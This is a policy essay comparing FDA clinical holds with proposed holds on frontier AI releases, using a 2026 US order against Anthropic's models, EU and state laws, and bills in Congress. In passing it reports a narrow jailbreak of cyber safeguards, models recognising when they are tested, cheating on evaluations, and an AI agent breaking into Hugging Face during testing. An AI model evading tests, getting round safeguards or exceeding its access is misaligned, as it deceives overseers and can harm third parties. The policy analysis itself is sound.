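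President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

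The 30 days resemble FDA's review period for a new drug trial, but a drug sponsor has to wait until that period ends. An AI developer can give the government fewer days or none, and the order sets no consequence for what reviewers find or what the developer leaves out. The order therefore does not allow the government to delay a model for missing evidence, or even for proven danger.

The NSA's tests also differ from FDA's review because they measure how capable a model is at cyberattacks. They can show that a model needs a closer look, but not whether its developer has tested its safeguards adequately. A model would not qualify for review just because it had undergone no biology tests.

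### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

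Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total, attacking the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

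At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered access anywhere in the world, including by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter and reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

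Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

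Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was the company under restriction, and it tested only the examples Amazon had found. Someone had found the technique within three days of the release, so an official could still reasonably have wondered what else it might unlock.

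The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He listed the approved organisations in an annex and cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

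By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
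- to report significant jailbreaks quickly
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* described the conditions Lutnick attached to the reversal as apparently necessary for the model to come back online.

### Whether the June order rested on a risk or on a gap

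The legal grounds were about risk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

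Neither mentions missing information. The government could argue that a risk is unacceptable when nobody knows how well the safeguards work, much as FDA could argue that an unmeasured danger is unreasonable. Officials did not make that argument publicly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the government's technical assessments came from CAISI and that this kind of letter did not require review by other departments.

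In substance, the order combined both findings. The government had evidence of one weakness in Fable 5's safeguards but did not know how far it extended. FDA was in a similar position when it placed clinical holds on two Regenxbio gene therapies after one child developed a tumour.

Lawyers doubted that the export-control laws reached this far. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also noted that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The firm found no precedent for using rules about particular countries' military intelligence services to require a licence for every foreign person.

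No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A developer in Anthropic's position would have a harder case than Vanda did. Vanda could argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that FDA's decision was arbitrary, but the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions under it from that kind of review. A challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

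### The GPT-5.6 delay, and how both cases compare with a clinical hold

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling the arrangement a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the following weeks, while officials developed a repeatable process for later releases.

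No one has identified any legal force behind the request, but OpenAI had just seen the government make its main competitor switch off two models. Kessler acknowledged this pressure when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary process.

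| | FDA hold for missing data | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | GPT-5.6 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulation that names missing information as a ground | Export-control rules on national security and diversion | A request |
| Written deficiency | Yes, within 30 days of the hold | None in the 12 June letter | None made public |
| What would end it | Steps listed in the hold letter | A licence, or terms reached in talks | Not made public |
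| Deadline for the government's answer | 30 days after a complete response | None in the letter | None made public |
| Length | Median of 111 days for new INDs that came off hold within a year (fiscal 2013) | 18 days for Fable 5 | OpenAI expected weeks |

Anthropic could seek relief by applying for a licence, but Lutnick's letter described no safety problem for it to correct. The company inferred the concern from conversations and from a report that it believed was the basis of the order. An FDA sponsor may also wait weeks for its hold letter, but the agency normally explains the reasons by telephone when the hold begins.

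FDA must also usually try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. A few days of discussion might have spared Anthropic's customers the shutdown, but the jailbreak would have remained usable during that time. Whether skipping discussion was justified depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the 12 June letter gave no details about that.

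The June order took much less time to resolve than most clinical holds because Anthropic could retrain a classifier in days, while a dog study can take nine months or more. The order also restricted a product the public was already using, whereas FDA can hold a new trial before anyone takes the drug. The 26 June letter worked like a partial hold, since it allowed limited use by a group that officials considered lower risk.

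### A hidden licensing system, or the start of a proper one

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. He writes that nobody knows what made the affected models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but he thinks it would at least follow an established process with technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. He thinks the administration's informal system may be worse because it has none of these.

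Londoño's criticism of the June order is largely convincing, and Kessler's testimony supports his claim that the voluntary process is only partly voluntary. But he is too generous to FDA, which does not publish hold letters and can order a hold for missing information without identifying a specific risk. He also predicts that companies that refuse the government's tests will face retaliation. Yet the government restricted Anthropic's models even though the company had cooperated with government testers before the launch. This suggests a different problem, that passing the voluntary review gives a developer no protection.

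Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), written days after Trump signed the June order, argues that section 3 of the order contains the groundwork for mandatory review because it creates a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Cybersecurity suits such a test because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. The article objects that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating. It also reports that the earlier draft allowed 90 days for review instead of 30.

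The argument about binding reluctant developers is sound. The technical claim is weaker, because OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on one cyber test, and Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised that they were being tested. A classified test would be harder to train on, but developers would also find it harder to know in advance what evidence they needed. Besides a threshold that triggers review, a hold power needs a rule, like FDA's, for what happens when reviewers finish and still cannot assess the risk.

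The article's proposal probably would not have prevented the June dispute either, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and a benchmark of what a model can do doesn't measure that. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks and proposed scoring each one on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it.

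### What the European Union can demand

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations unless the provider shows otherwise. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

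The EU AI Act does not require a provider to wait for permission, so a model can go on sale in Europe before the Commission has read anything about it. Suppose a developer releases a model this way without a usable test of how it behaves when working unsupervised. The Commission could proceed as follows.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and specify the information required, as an FDA hold letter specifies the deficiencies. If the developer refuses, or supplies incomplete or misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

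If the developer answers that no such test exists, the Commission can turn to Article 92, which expressly allows it to evaluate the model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. FDA has no equivalent step in its review of a new trial, because it relies on the sponsor to run the missing study.

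Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. It is unclear whether it can do this solely because evidence is missing. The same article lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

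The Commission could argue that it may restrict a model whose provider has failed to do the required evaluations, even if the Commission has found no danger. The provider could answer that it would be odd for the Commission to need strong evidence for a milder measure but none for the harshest. The provider probably has the better argument, at least while the Commission can still test the model itself, because EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have a stronger case for restriction if the provider refused to allow testing.

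Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The companies make this judgment themselves, as they do under their own safety policies.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

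A developer that releases a model without publishing the summary breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not let any state agency stop the release. It also leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so a company can comply by publishing a thin assessment. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

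New York came closer to controlling releases. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", wording close to FDA's unreasonable-risk ground for clinical holds. The amended law dropped that ban and adopted publication duties similar to California's, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even the original ban covered only risk, not missing evidence, although a developer that had run no tests would have struggled to show that it had complied.

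### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline can still release its models.

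Congress has not passed any of the bills that would change this. One proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

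In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, with provisions on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding that it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

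The written finding would have given Anthropic what it lacked on 12 June. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is a much higher bar than FDA's "unreasonable and significant risk", and section 8 of the bill has no separate ground for missing information. The provisional order comes closest. A 45-day order would have covered the 25 days OpenAI needed to determine whether Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. However, a Secretary would have had to treat "cannot rule out" as a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophe, and a developer would have a good argument against that reading.

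Anthropic's own draft bill would set an even higher bar, and missing tests alone would not meet it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline that included mandatory risk assessments and government authority to block models it deems unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

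Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator can then stop a release for lack of evidence, without finding any danger, by withholding approval. This is closer to Hassett's comparison with FDA approval than to the clinical hold system, under which a trial can start after 30 days if FDA does nothing. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something similar for high-risk systems, which would have to demonstrate safety in government testing facilities, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill.

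Two other proposals are changing quickly. Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, these two and the MONITOR Act would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the draft of 4 June, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

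Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Trump will still be able to veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for requiring developers to manage these risks but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

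## What a rule allowing AI release holds for incomplete tests would need

FDA can stop a trial over missing data without serious disruption because sponsors know roughly what to file and qualified reviewers read it. The trial starts if FDA does not respond, and FDA explains in a letter what would end a hold. A release hold, a government order delaying the release of an AI model, would need an equivalent of each of these features. Developers and governments have already built some of these equivalents, but nobody has combined them in one rule.

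### The file a developer would submit

An office can judge a file incomplete only after someone has defined what a complete file contains. California and the EU have begun to do this, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the requirements of both. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. This duty to revise is useful because a model that could only write text poses different risks once it can run programs.

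Neither system gives a reviewer what FDA receives. California's summaries can leave out the underlying results, and the European Commission may see nothing until after the release. A file that could support a hold decision would identify the exact version of the model, its tools and its safeguards. It would contain full results, including the attempts that testers discarded, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. It would also name the people who concluded that the release was reasonably safe, as a drug sponsor must for its animal studies.

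A safety case should explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which test results alone do not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The burden falls on the developer, because a weak argument fails even if nobody has found a danger.

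On 28 September 2026, OpenAI adopted the idea for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training. They do not apply to employees' use of a model or to its release, so they would not produce the file a release hold needs.

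Some of OpenAI's procedures would still be worth copying. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in Chinese by 卜, reports that a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company starts a procedure to pause every affected run. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, but if the dissent went into the file, an outside reviewer would learn where the developer's own staff thought the evidence was weak.

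The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of present practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. Feakins and colleagues make a more basic complaint about AI safety cases, which is that developers tend to write them after training and argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers build their safety argument from the start of design. An aeroplane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that merely confirms a decision.

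Involving the regulator before a model is trained would help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the risks grow, they would submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, and some runs might eventually need regulators' approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours a licensing system modelled on FDA, the aviation regulator and the nuclear regulator, in which developers would make a safety case for release before development begins. At that stage the safety case could only be a plan, because there would be no model to test, but it would let the developer and the regulator agree on the tests in advance, much as sponsors of gene therapies now meet FDA before filing.

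### Minimum tests that grow with the release

AI has no equivalent of M3(R2), the guideline that sets how many weeks of animal data a drug sponsor needs for a trial of a given length. The closest thing is a company's own system of stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review run by OpenAI to advance. The post describes kinds of protection at each stage but does not specify a minimum set of tests.

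A public schedule might look like the one below. The categories are illustrative, and each row adds to the requirements above it.

| Who can use the model | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 vetted customers | Cyber and biological tests with every tool switched on, plus working monitoring |
| The public, through the developer's servers | Attacks on the safeguards by outside testers, plus results from the vetted customers' use |
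| Anyone who downloads a copy | Tests with the safeguards removed, and after outsiders have retrained the model |

Downloadable models need the most evidence because the developer cannot recall them, just as a doctor cannot withdraw a gene therapy after one dose. A schedule for releases would also not cover a developer's own testing, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Industry may write the first such schedule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.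 Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that in November Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for developers to agree on how to evaluate frontier models and how to probe one another's safety cases for weaknesses.

A government could adopt SAFA's list, as FDA adopted M3(R2) after international talks, but it would have to watch for self-interest. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in writing the standards.

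### Who would review the file, and what happens if nobody answers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, has about 30 staff. Industry insiders doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If reviewing one file kept ten people busy for a month, CAISI could review three at a time and do no other work.

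SAFA's founders have not decided whether it will test models itself, and they plan to launch it without government oversight. The lack of oversight was partly the government's choice. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

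Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators from outside the government would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each developer and its models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists (Baker Botts). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would use fees from AI companies to fund a new authority that manages federal testing (Broadband Breakfast). A workable office could combine the two ideas. Registered evaluators would run the tests, government staff would decide, and fees would pay for both. The office should choose the evaluator for each file, because METR's agreement with OpenAI showed how much control a developer can keep over testers it invites.

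With so few reviewers, it matters a great deal what happens when the agency doesn't respond in time. Under a licensing system like Senator Schiff's, an overworked office would stop releases by falling behind. If the FDA default applied instead, a developer could release a model after 30 days even if no one had read the file. Neither result is good, but the FDA default at least gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

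Releasing a downloadable model should require written permission, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. FDA already makes a comparable exception by requiring written permission for trials that enrol people without their consent. The people an AI model could harm have not consented either, which is some reason to require permission for every release. A legislature that found this reason decisive would be choosing a licensing system over a hold power.

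### The letter, the deadline and the appeal

The closest thing to a hold letter in AI law is the EU's request for information. American law has no equivalent, and the June letter that shut down Fable 5 identified no safety problem for Anthropic to correct. A useful letter would identify the harm, the missing test, the result that would resolve the concern, and a narrower release allowed in the meantime. It should also leave the developer free to keep testing. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August until each task met a stricter security standard, it moved safety and alignment work to new environments first.

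FDA's deadlines would be too slow for AI releases. FDA can take 30 days to review a file, 30 more to write the letter explaining the hold and another 30 to answer the sponsor's response, for a total of 90 days plus the time to run the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after the first limited release of GPT-5.6, so a developer could finish the process after it had already replaced the model. Seven days for the letter and 14 for the answer would be demanding but possible for an office with enough staff. If FDA answers late, the trial stays on hold, but a rule for AI models could send the dispute straight to appeal when the answer is late.

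No existing appeal process would be fast enough for AI release holds. Vanda waited about 13 months from its FDA hold to the court's ruling. The rule could require a standing panel of technical experts to decide appeals within 30 days, with the hold in force until then.

Anthropic's draft would reverse the order of events, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. That suits a dispute about how dangerous a model is, but a missing test is simpler to settle, because a panel or a judge can check whether a published list required the test and whether the file contains the results.

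*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that procedures like these would protect developers well enough even if the First Amendment covers language models. This is plausible for a system with written reasons, deadlines and appeals. But if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it would normally expect the government to justify blocking the release. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes the developer supply the evidence.

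### A model tested without its strongest tools

Suppose a developer files on 1 March to release a model to the public through its own servers. Users will be able to give the model a web browser and a place to run programs, and to have up to 50 copies work together for 24 hours. The file includes tests for cyber and biological misuse, in which the model completed none of 20 simulated attacks on computer networks and did worse than most experts on biology questions. But every test used a single copy, working for an hour with a basic command line and no browser.

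A drug sponsor makes the same mistake when it tests animals for 14 days and proposes to dose people for 28. The tests are sound, but they cover less exposure than the release would bring. On 11 March a reviewer asks for results with the tools on. The developer has none and does not want to delay, so on 30 March the office issues a partial hold. The model may go out on 31 March without the browser, the longer sessions or the parallel copies. The letter follows on 6 April:

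> The tests in the file used one copy of the model, working for one hour without a browser. The release would let a user run 50 copies for 24 hours with a browser. From these results, this office cannot assess how much the release would help a user attack a network or make a biological weapon. To correct this, the developer would need to repeat both sets of tests on the release version with every tool on, running each of the 20 network attacks 45 times with the misuse filters off and 45 times with them on. An outside team would also need to spend two weeks trying to get past the filters.

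The reason for 45 attempts is that a model that completes an attack only one time in 20 has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in that many tries (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). Twenty attacks at 90 attempts each makes 1,800 runs, which would take the developer nine days with enough computers to run 200 at once. For the biology test, specialists might need three weeks to grade the model's help on harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones.

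The developer responds on 28 April. With the filters off, the model now completes six of the 20 attacks at least once. With them on, it completes none, and the outside team found no way past them. The biology scores have barely changed. The office lifts the hold on 12 May, its deadline to answer. The tools reach the public six weeks late, and the office has learned that only the filters prevent users from carrying out attacks with the model.

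If the outside team had got past the filters, the office could not have continued the hold on the ground of missing information, because it would have had the information. It would have needed a separate power, like FDA's unreasonable-risk ground, and evidence to support using it. The rule should state this. Otherwise an office that disliked the results could keep asking for more.

OpenAI had a similar gap in its testing in July 2026, although nobody outside the company ordered it to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that its existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single steps, and restored limited access. Developers can therefore fill this kind of gap. But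 OpenAI knew which tests to build only after people had used the model, so a reviewer with the same information beforehand might not have noticed that anything was missing.

### A hold that no test can lift

Now suppose the developer ran every test with the tools on and got good results. The office writes instead that the file does not show the model will stay within its users' instructions when it works unsupervised. This is a serious concern after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers have no accepted test for this behaviour, mainly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

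The developer submits 3,000 simulated tasks with no serious violation. If the simulations represented real use, the true rate of serious violations would probably be below one in 1,000. The office replies that the model mentioned being tested in 300 of the runs. The developer points to the other 2,700, and the office replies that a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The developer then rebuilds the simulations from real users' records so that they look authentic, and the office replies that a realistic record does not prove the model believed it was real.

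The developer's replies are all accurate and on time. The appeal panel asks whether the office's doubt is reasonable, and it is. The office could send the same letter about any competing model, so if it treats developers consistently, it will stop every new frontier model without a legislature having voted to do so.

FDA's rule rarely has this effect, because regulators have agreed on what evidence is enough. They accept a nine-month dog study, though it does not prove that a drug is safe to take for a year, and they divide a dose by ten by convention. Judge Bates also held that the law itself assumes animal results bear on people. Nobody has reached a similar agreement on what a simulated task shows about how an AI model will behave in real use. The developer in this example has plenty of data, but there is no standard that would let the office allow the release.

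Some people would welcome an open-ended stop. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on model development that companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed industry-wide limits, with the first threshold focused on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

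These proposals also make progress wait for a method that does not yet exist, but everyone would know the limit in advance, and it would bind all the companies that agreed to it. Pachocki has not specified the limit or the milestone. Legislators, or developers acting by agreement, should decide openly whether to stop until the science improves. A reviewer should not be able to make that decision indirectly by writing a deficiency letter that nobody can answer.

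### The argument that AI models are not drugs

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that the comparison with FDA is mistaken. He wrote the piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in May, when the White House was considering mandatory review. He writes that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks are bounded and measurable, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters across a nearly infinite range of inputs. He draws on his colleague Bronwyn Howell's distinction between risk, where probabilities can be estimated, and uncertainty, where what might go wrong is unknown. Because even developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, he doubts that a government could certify a model as safe and thinks a certificate would offer "a false sense of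 security".

Drugs and AI models differ less than this contrast suggests. A given version of a model is as fixed as a molecule, a drug's risks are far from fully measured before its first human trial, and human bodies vary. They still differ, because a trial protocol limits who takes the drug and how much, while users can ask a released model for anything, and some try hard to make it misbehave. Clean test results therefore cover a smaller share of what will happen after a model's release than of what will happen in a drug trial.

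Lyons also argues against certification, which a clinical hold doesn't involve. When FDA lets a trial proceed, it has concluded only that it has enough information to assess the risk and no reason to stop the trial. Similarly, an office that held the model in the earlier example until the developer tested its tools would not be vouching for the model by then allowing its release, though some customers would probably assume that it was. Lyons's reasoning is much stronger when no accepted test exists. If the dangers are unknown unknowns, information about them can never be sufficient, and a rule modelled on FDA's would block releases permanently.

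His alternative is to rely on companies and courts. He notes that Anthropic tested its Mythos model, found its dangers, and limited access to it, all without a mandate. That example also weakens his claim about measurement, because the tests did reveal a dangerous ability. Self-policing has not always been enough, either. The Hugging Face break-in came two months after he wrote. In November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which is some evidence that commercial incentives discourage caution as well as encourage it.

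Lyons expects lawsuits to reveal, case by case, which abilities and design choices cause injury, and industry standards to follow. This could work for frequent, modest harms, but it is a poor way to learn about biological weapons. Wendy Wagner's work on chemicals also suggests that fear of liability can discourage a company from running the test.

His argument about competition is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than a startup can, and he observes that economists were not surprised when Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. A size threshold would remove most of that problem. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A threshold would not address his other point, that developers who must all meet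 the same requirements tend to build similar products.

### Keeping a hold from becoming permanent

The simplest safeguard is to treat a developer that skipped an available test differently from one that has no test to run. If a test exists, the hold should last until the developer files the results, because the developer controls the delay. If no accepted test exists, the office should be able to restrict the release only for a limited time, after which it must either find an unreasonable risk or allow the release.

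The rule's effect would then depend on who decides whether a test exists. A published list would settle most cases, since the office could impose an indefinite hold only for a test on it. But developers can train models on a published test, and a test can become too easy, as ExploitBench did. The office could publish the type of test and the required number of attempts, keep the actual tasks secret, and remove any test that no longer distinguishes between models.

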